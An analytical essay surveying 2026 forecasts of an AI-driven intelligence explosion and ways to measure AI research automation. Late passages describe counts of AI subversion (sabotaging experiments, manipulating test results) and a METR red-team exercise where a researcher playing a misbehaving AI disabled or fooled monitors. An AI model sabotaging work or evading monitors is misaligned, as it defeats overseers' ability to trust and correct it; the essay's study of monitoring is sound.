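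They agreed that the gap between 15% and 50% is not huge. To close it, an observation would have to be five or six times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. One good measurement could do that, but only if both people agreed on how likely the observation was in each case. Forecasters usually don't, because they start from different premises. Erdil mainly doubts the software-driven explosion itself. Chips and hard-to-automate tasks account for part of that doubt, but other premises matter just as much.

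### Does skill at AI research carry over?

In the AI Futures Project's forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an automated AI researcher masters nearly every other field within months. METR's assessment of Anthropic is not evidence for this step, as Tadepalli objected. People with long timelines usually dispute the step because they think learning other fields takes data that an AI company doesn't have. Tadepalli finds such a data limit plausible for "fuzzy" tasks, but has not thought about it enough to take a side.

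*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The report calls the missing material "last-mile" data. An AI company can record everything its own researchers do, but it has little data on how a chemist runs a laboratory or a manager runs a factory. It could therefore automate all of its own research and still be unable to do the chemist's or the manager's job.

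How long that lasts depends partly on sample efficiency, meaning how much an AI learns from a limited amount of data, and on how much trial and error a field needs. A problem that needs twelve experiments in sequence, each lasting a month, takes a year to solve, however clever the experimenter is. Simulations or automated laboratories could shorten this in some fields, but nobody knows how many.

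Of these two obstacles, a lack of data matters more for the date of TED-AI than slow trials do. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that clinical trials and regulation will limit medical progress more than ever in the age of AI. Human experts have to wait for trials too, so an AI could be better than all of them without new drugs arriving much sooner. Slow trials could therefore limit AI's effect on the world while hardly changing the date of TED-AI. A lack of data could delay TED-AI because an AI that has never seen good examples of a job may be worse at it than the people who do it.

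Patel (2026) argues the opposite in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Patel expects AI research to go the same way because, like math, it has results that a computer can check and many overlooked combinations of known ideas. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

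Toby Ord looks at the same results in mathematics and sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and thinks AI research needs it less than mathematics does. This is because mathematicians want to understand, and a proof is often only a means to that, while an AI company mostly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and can use one without knowing why it works. This is a good answer to Ord, but in the year's tests of open-ended AI research, agents did the engineering and still failed to answer the question, which suggests that choosing what to try matters in AI research too.

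Patel expects carry-over because learning methods are general. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives two main examples. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. Reasoning models started with school mathematics and simple coding problems. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting AI to be generally capable even if the AI that did the research was not.

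GPT-6 fits either view. Patel says it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor, and concludes that AI is still narrow but far broader than GPT-3 was. A sceptic would say that two years of reasoning models have produced enormous gains on checkable tasks but have not yet mastered an ordinary task whose results are hard to check. If research ran ten times as fast, another two years of gains carrying over from checkable tasks to other tasks would take about ten weeks, unless that process depends on examples that only people outside the company can provide.

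Patel has some evidence that it doesn't. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text, which takes no expertise in other fields. But the comparison covers only pretraining, and a lack of outside expertise would matter most in later training, when a model learns to do professional work.

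Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI research can be checked only after someone defines a measure that models can't game, and that finding such measures is most of the work. Patel suggests several, including a model's loss on unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Loss is a doubtful choice because OpenAI's recent improvements in it have not shown up in capability indexes. Learning a new game quickly is closer to the ability in dispute.

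Kokotajlo expects AI's need for large amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates. He may be right, since improving sample efficiency is itself an AI research problem. But nobody has shown that automated researchers can solve it, and a forecast of only months between automated research and TED-AI depends on them doing so.

Paul Christiano's warnings depend less on this assumption. Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Such a system might still be worse than experts at many jobs.

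### Which precedent counts?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slow transition because they see AI as a technology like electricity and the internet. Robin Hanson's older objection was to a narrower scenario, in which a small team with resources "tiny on a global scale" finds one big improvement in AI software and races ahead (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Such runaway teams have been rare in history, but that is weak evidence about today's leading AI companies, which are enormous and have close rivals.

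People who expect a fast takeoff focus on the number of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a fast-growing population of AI researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. But the number of human researchers has also grown since the 1950s and 1960s, and productivity now grows more slowly. Paul Romer's Nobel-winning model predicts that economic growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, says postwar American data completely contradict that prediction.

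This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. In the standard equation for research progress, if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology ends up growing at r × n. With an r of 1.5 and 4% more researchers each year, technology grows by 6% a year and never accelerates, even though r is above 1. With the same r, progress accelerates if better technology itself supplies more researchers. Human research never had a feedback loop that tight, since a better jet engine doesn't produce more engineers. The postwar record can therefore help to estimate r, but it doesn't show what happens once technology supplies its own researchers.

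The reason for the slowdown also matters. According to Ritter, the White House science office appears to blame institutional problems at universities and funding agencies, which an AI company would mostly escape. Many economists think discoveries get harder to make as knowledge accumulates, which would affect an AI company too. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find signs of this in AI research, where progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Models of an intelligence explosion already assume that ideas get harder to find, though, so the dispute is about how quickly this happens.

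Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the current feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Someone expecting a fast takeoff could accept that estimate. If people can focus on the work AI can't do, raising the automated share of research from 60% to 70% increases uplift only from 2.5x to 3.3x, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases it from 10x to 100x. The loop would then look weak until automation was nearly complete.

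In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains after that point. If Naam is right, a huge automated workforce would mostly duplicate its own work, r would be low and the loop would stay weak.

### How far does a short trend reach?

Mowshowitz warns that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can dramatically change the date. For example, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rise by about 29. Suppose that full automation of AI research needs another 60 points (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). That would take four years if the old pace returns, just over two if the new pace holds, and about 15 months if the pace keeps doubling every year. A single year of noisy scores can't rule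 out any of these scenarios.

Forecasters have nevertheless made large revisions based on short periods of evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues made their April revision after three to five months of unexpectedly fast progress in coding agents. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least "the better part of a decade" away, but changed his estimate to 2030 within three months. In Patel's earlier interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now gives about a one-in-three chance within a year if nobody slows down. His estimates may not refer to exactly the same milestone, but the change is too large for definitions to explain.

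One defence of these revisions is that the earlier forecasts were too slow. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and says "I could well be next." However, no forecaster extends every trend. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in training compute and research staff, which made the dates later.

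Forecasters decide which trends to extend largely based on their view of the feedback loop. Those who think the loop is closing expect progress to keep accelerating after Anthropic's faster year, while others see that year as a step to a new steady pace, like the one OpenAI made in 2024. The AI Futures Project admits in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the same disagreement over METR's time horizon can produce vastly different forecasts.

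### Inside the laboratory or across the economy?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: AI will soon automate and accelerate its own development, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Moll and Imas come close to accepting the first two but reject the third, at least for the next 10 to 15 years.

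Moll and Imas have bet, for economic reasons, that real US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. For growth to reach 15%, automation would have to spread quickly through every industry, and consumers would have to keep spending on what machines produce. Spending on scarce materials, or on services people want from a person, would hold growth down. Moll and Imas could win the bet even if Patel is right about superintelligence by 2030.

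AI insiders disagree with Moll and Imas about growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year, and Douglas has suggested planning for an economy that doubles. Moll and Imas reply that growth of 16.6% a year would make a country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They suspect that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings, which have changed much faster than hospitals or building sites. Their bet is a loose test of this argument, because growth of 12% would contradict it without making them lose.

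Revenue, an indicator that falls somewhere between laboratory results and economy-wide data, can also be interpreted in two ways. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. A sceptic could say that higher benchmark scores aren't turning into useful work. But in introducing Naam's essay, Smith quotes a post reporting that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company ranks automating AI research above making models that sell. A company with that priority could improve its models faster while its revenue growth slowed. Smith thinks the whole dispute may matter less than its participants think, since the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion in 2027.

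### Where people stood in late 2026

The table is ordered roughly from the earliest dates to the most sceptical positions. It includes Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, whose June interview Reed (2026) summarises.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of that year |
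| Kokotajlo, to Patel | November 27 | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano, to Patel | November 16 | About a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year |
| Mowshowitz | November 18 | Somewhat under 50% for a SAR in 2027 |
| Irving, in Reed | June 29 | Superintelligence could arrive within two to three years |
| Patel | November 13 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years; better than experts in every field by 2030 |
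| Tadepalli | November 22 | Superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely |
| Erdil, to Patel | November 27 | 10–20% chance of a software-driven explosion within three years; median for full automation 2040 |
| Naam (technology writer) | September 27 | Very rapid progress, but no sudden explosion soon |
| Moll and Imas (economists) | September 9 | Capabilities explosion under way; economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely for 10–15 years |

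Some of these forecasters disagree less than they seem to. Christiano's one chance in three also makes superintelligence within a year unlikely, so Christiano and Tadepalli may differ more in tone than in probability. Christiano and Erdil do differ in probability. If Christiano's one in three applied afresh each year, it would amount to about 70% over three years, compared with Erdil's 10–20%. Part of that difference arises because Christiano's estimate, like the AI Futures Project's, assumes that nobody deliberately slows down.

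### Would more data settle it?

Toner and colleagues doubt that it would. The participants in CSET's workshop with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. The report describes four ways that automation could go:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and its boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond.
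- **Fizzle:** AI still does more and more of the research, but the results are too meagre to keep improvement going.
- **Amdahl's law** (a rule about bottlenecks in computing): some activities never become automatic, and they set the pace.
- **Expanding pie:** progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work that AI can't yet do.

All four begin with AI taking over some research tasks and researchers getting more done, so the early data would look much the same. Both groups can also explain away results that don't fit. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. One group could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and the other could blame poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI automated more tasks, one group expected the rest to be automated faster, while the other replied that the tasks already automated were unusually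 easy to specify and check.

Events since then mostly support the report. Models improved at using computers faster than forecasters expected in 2025, which favoured the group expecting fast progress. But sceptics can reply that the standard test consists of simple tasks, and can now point to open-ended research instead.

Forecasters also drew different conclusions from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier, while Tadepalli came to doubt that AI explained most of the acceleration. Sixteen days after the assessment came out, Naam argued that reality was falling further behind the forecasts. Patel and Christiano did become much more worried over the autumn, so evidence can still change people's minds, though it seems to have much less effect on those with firm theories.

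The disagreement has nonetheless narrowed. In 2025, some observers still compared AI research tools to spreadsheets replacing paper. By late 2026, Naam accepted that AI was helping to improve itself, and the debate had shifted to whether the gains would keep compounding.

The next round of evidence may be just as ambiguous. Erdil, the sceptic, predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games store. Patel proposed quick mastery of unfamiliar games as a measure of general intelligence. If AI starts beating new games next year, Patel can count it as a step towards superintelligence, while Erdil can point out that he predicted it without expecting an intelligence explosion. They would learn more from how much practice the AI needed than from whether it won.

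### What forecasters have at stake

METR published its assessment on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) discusses the report alongside the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking, and notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report's most useful evidence was redacted. Investors would pay more for a company whose product speeds up its own development. This incentive is a reason to want the redacted evidence, but it doesn't make METR's estimate wrong.

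*Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) reproduces an October speech to the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting about what Jack Clark of Anthropic considers the early stages of the singularity, or runaway technological change. Clark admits that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave his forecast as a private citizen. He wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which would be expensive for OpenAI.

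Scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic joined the September warning about an intelligence explosion and its call for governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). People who call for limits on their own employers deserve extra credence, but only a limited amount, because warning that a product may soon be overwhelmingly powerful also advertises it.

Sceptics and commentators also have interests. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, and works for a company that a pause would hurt. Patel's podcast depends on an audience for conversations about AI, and its sponsors have included xAI's Grok Bot (see the page for *Noam Brown*, Patel, 2026). The AI Futures Project became famous for a scenario named after 2027, so an intelligence explosion that year would vindicate it. Naam has published a series of sceptical essays, so an explosion would embarrass him. Moll and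 Imas also have reputations at stake, but their bet gives them a financial reason to be right.

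## Which readings should change a forecast?

Most new evidence about AI should hardly change a forecast, because both sides expected it. Suppose a forecaster gives a software-driven explosion a 30% chance. If a new benchmark record is 90% likely when an explosion is coming and 80% likely when it isn't, seeing one raises the forecast only to about 33%. Now suppose progress keeps accelerating at a company whose compute is flat. If that is 40% likely when an explosion is coming and 5% likely when it isn't, seeing it raises the forecast from 30% to about 77%.

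Evidence of that kind is much harder to get than a benchmark score. An ideal indicator would change before the pace of research does, be visible to people outside the company, and be hard to manipulate. No indicator proposed so far does well on all three.

### Fourteen measures of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures. Some come from experiments on AI systems, and others from staff surveys, logs of daily work or company records. The table covers nine of them, and its assessments largely follow the paper's own account of their limits.

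| Measure | Does it lead or lag? | Can outsiders see it? | How can it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Leads | Yes | Test questions leak into training data, and companies can leave out weak results |
| Trials comparing AI alone, people alone and both together | Leads | If published | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Lags | Roughly | It improves whether or not AI is the cause |
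| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Roughly current | If published | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI's part in major research decisions | Roughly current | No | Researchers may play it down to protect their reputations |
| How researchers spend their time | Roughly current | No | Company priorities also change it |
| Split of compute between uses | Roughly current | Rough estimates only | Companies classify uses differently |
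| Capital's share of research spending | Lags | No | Bigger training runs also raise it |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Roughly current | No | Staff may grant exceptions, or approve requests without looking |

Most leading indicators are tests, and companies are running out of hard ones. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

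Capital's share is the percentage of research spending that goes on compute. It should rise as AI takes over work from people. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff, a share of 75%. If AI lets it halve its staff costs, the share rises to 86%. If it automates nothing but doubles its compute spending, the share also rises to 86%. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need the number of researchers and the split of compute between training models and running AI agents inside the company. This is why Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the measures together.

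A record of how researchers spend their time could be more informative. Under the proposal, software would monitor researchers' screens and sort their work into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. This would help convert Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code per engineer into an uplift. In Kwa's model, that uplift ranges from 3.7 to about 12, depending on how easily coding can replace other work. The same equations imply that researchers now spend about 4% of their time coding if the uplift is 3.7, and 96% if it is about 12. Even a crude log could be enough to distinguish these cases. However, it would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff may not want the software.

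Counts of AI subversion cover cases in which an AI tries to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating a test result. The company would record how it caught each attempt, how much damage the attempt could have done, and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A rising count means that AI needs more supervision, but it is weak evidence of how soon AI will automate research. It could, however, lead a company or a government to slow down, which most of the forecasts assume won't happen.

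A low count of incidents is weak evidence that models behave well. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring this way. The count will also rise when a company improves its monitoring, even if its models behave no worse.

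Companies would collect most of these figures themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company that is selling shares or coding agents has an incentive to overstate it, so it isn't obvious whether to adjust a company's figures up or down.

### A list of sixty tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking automation task by task. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations, which economists use to estimate how much of each job AI could do. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help here. One listed task, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything an AI researcher does.

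Epoch AI's first version lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. The operations category, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large chip clusters working, and keeping customer-facing systems stable. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result.

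A list like this would separate kinds of work that a single number combines. For example, OpenAI's agents usually succeed at monitoring training runs but usually fail at writing code to serve models. The list is also public, so researchers at any company can correct it. The ratings are Epoch AI's opinions for now, but surveys or logs of how companies use AI internally could eventually replace them.

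Extrapolating the average rating could be very misleading when AI is close to automating all the tasks. Suppose AI does 59 of 60 tasks by itself but adds nothing to the last one, choosing the direction of research. The average rating is 4.92. If AI then masters the last task, the average rises by only 0.08, but AI can now do research without waiting for people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues make the same point about their own measures. The lowest ratings therefore deserve more attention than the average, especially for tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe. Epoch AI divided those tasks more finely because people disagree about them most.

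Some low ratings may never matter. For example, an AI that shares information directly with other AIs may not need to write a memo summarising its findings. Epoch AI accepts that if AI finds a way of doing research unlike the human one, a list of human tasks would miss it completely.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has committed to watching for a threshold in automated research, which it set in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can reach this threshold in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is the doubling of overall progress that Cotra summarised, provided that it is plausibly due to AI and that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

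An earlier version of the policy described compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic reworded it after readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work five times as fast for progress to double. If so, doubling their productivity would speed up progress by only about a third, assuming a simple power law.

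In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though the company was uncertain about this. The next day it announced in another amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. These statements are compatible, since the policy applies if Anthropic should "observe or expect" a doubling, and the November 9 statement concerned a single model.

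The announcement probably shouldn't move a forecast very far if the forecaster has already taken account of METR's assessment, which used much of Anthropic's data. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The condition about the trend is more interesting because, if Anthropic applied its own definition, people who can see its internal forecasts think further acceleration is likely. That matters for the speed of takeoff as well as its date, but outsiders can't check it, because those forecasts were among the evidence that Anthropic had METR leave out.

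The threshold itself has no special significance for a forecast. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish METR's figure of 1.97 from 2.

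The delay is more worrying than the rounding. METR's review came out on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. A company moving at twice the old pace makes 32 weeks' worth of progress in that time. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

### How many models does it take to notice?

Even an honest company with good data would need time to notice. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index, and the pace doubles to 30. The company finishes a model every three months, and each score typically lands about 4 points above or below the trend, because some models are larger or better trained than others. (The 4 is invented.) An analyst fits a straight line to the models finished since the change. If the line happens to have exactly the right slope, the analyst's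 95% range for the new pace is:

| Time since the change | Models | Range for the new pace (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 8 to 52 |
| 9 months | 4 | 16 to 44 |
| 12 months | 5 | 20 to 40 |

If the analyst knows the old pace of 15 points a year exactly, that pace is still well inside the range after six months and just outside it after nine. If the analyst also has to estimate the old pace, from five earlier models over a year, the increase in pace could still be anywhere from 1 to 29 points a year after twelve months.

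Testing more models narrows the range less than waiting longer does. Testing one model a month instead of one every three months would still leave a range of 12 to 48 after six months. Access to unreleased models is therefore useful, but can't replace a longer record. Real scores are also less regular than the ones assumed here, because a one-off jump from a larger class of model can look just like a faster pace of progress.

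For takeoff, it matters more whether the pace keeps rising after it has doubled. If one company stays at 30 points a year and another starts at that pace but doubles it every year, they are 3 points apart after six months, which is less than the typical error in one model's score. After a year the gap is 13 points, which an analyst would probably notice, but by then the second company is improving at 60 points a year.

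Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how well an ideal observer could do. In their model, software improves in separate steps that arrive at random times, and the observer sees every one. The observer has to decide whether the steps are arriving at a constant rate, which means steady exponential growth, or at a rate that rises with each step, which leads to an explosion. The number of steps needed is approximately:

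n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate at each step, and z depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, z is about 1.64. The next table applies the formula to an example from Li and colleagues, in which λ is 1.40, β is 1.01 and software initially doubles about every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the observer has seen them | Pace of progress by then | Average time until the model reaches infinity |
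|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 6½ months | 1.7 times the original | 17 months |
| 10% | 29 | 11 months | 2.9 times | 17 months |
| 100% | 8 | 17 months | 8.7 times | 19 months |

The formula is least accurate for the largest improvements, and Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are not forecasts. But the pattern is informative, because someone who sees progress in small steps notices the acceleration long before someone who sees only big jumps. Anthropic's researchers see individual improvements to their training methods, while the public sees finished models, each of which combines many improvements. If this pattern holds, the public might learn of an explosion only when it was nearly over.

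Real observers would do worse than the ideal observer, who knows the original rate in advance and how much each step would raise it if an explosion were coming. With improvements of 10%, the typical error in the remaining time is about 14% of that time, whether seventeen months remain or two. Curves of this type have misled people before. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to world population over two thousand years, and it reached infinity on November 13, 2026.

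### What outsiders can see

Benchmark scores, release dates and METR's time horizons are public. Other data becomes public only if companies choose to publish it, as OpenAI did with figures on its agents' success rates and pretraining loss. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives Anthropic credit for revealing a lot that it didn't have to. But companies can stop publishing such figures when they become embarrassing or useful to a rival, and a forecast that relies on them would then have no new data.

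Outside evaluators see more, and their access has grown. For its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR received a confidential supplement that included an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For its autumn assessment, it saw far more internal data. Anthropic could still redact what METR published, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted evidence.

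This is an improvement because readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust. But the assessment covers one company over one period, so it can't show whether an acceleration lasted. METR would have to repeat it, preferably with the same measures and at several companies. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but testing a finished model shows what it can do, not how fast the company is building the next one.

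Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Their candidates for such reporting include the split of compute, capital's share of spending, AI's role in major decisions and incidents of subversion. Industry totals would protect secrets, but they could hide an acceleration at a single company, which would be enough to start a takeoff.

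### Observations to watch for in the next year

The table lists observations that are more likely under some views than others. The first is the most valuable and the hardest to get. Leading companies are unlikely to hold their compute flat for a year as an experiment, so in practice somebody would have to show that progress was growing faster than compute.

| Observation by late 2027 | View it favours | Who could see it |
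|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating while compute for both training and experiments is flat | A software-driven explosion has begun | The company and any evaluators it lets in |
| Progress speeds up and slows down with the supply of chips for experiments | Labour can't replace compute, so takeoff will be slow | The company and any evaluators it lets in |
| Anthropic's pace stays at about twice the old one while uplift keeps rising | Bottlenecks or harder problems are using up the extra labour | The public can see scores, but reliable figures for uplift would need company data |
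| Anthropic's pace falls back to what it was before October 2025 | Much of the acceleration was a one-off gain from new training methods or larger models | The public, after several more releases |
| Other companies speed up when their agents become as useful as Anthropic's | AI is causing the acceleration | The public can see scores but not how useful internal agents are |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss stops falling quickly after a few more training runs | OpenAI was working through a backlog of ideas | The public, if OpenAI keeps publishing the figures |
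| Agents answer unpublished research questions well enough to satisfy the people who posed them | A Superhuman AI Researcher is close | The public, because outsiders can run this test |
| Agents keep getting better at coding but not at work that is hard to check | An Automated Coder may come soon, but full automation of research will take longer | The public, in part |
| A new model quickly masters professions for which its developer had little data | The step from automated research to TED-AI will be short | The public, once the model is on sale |
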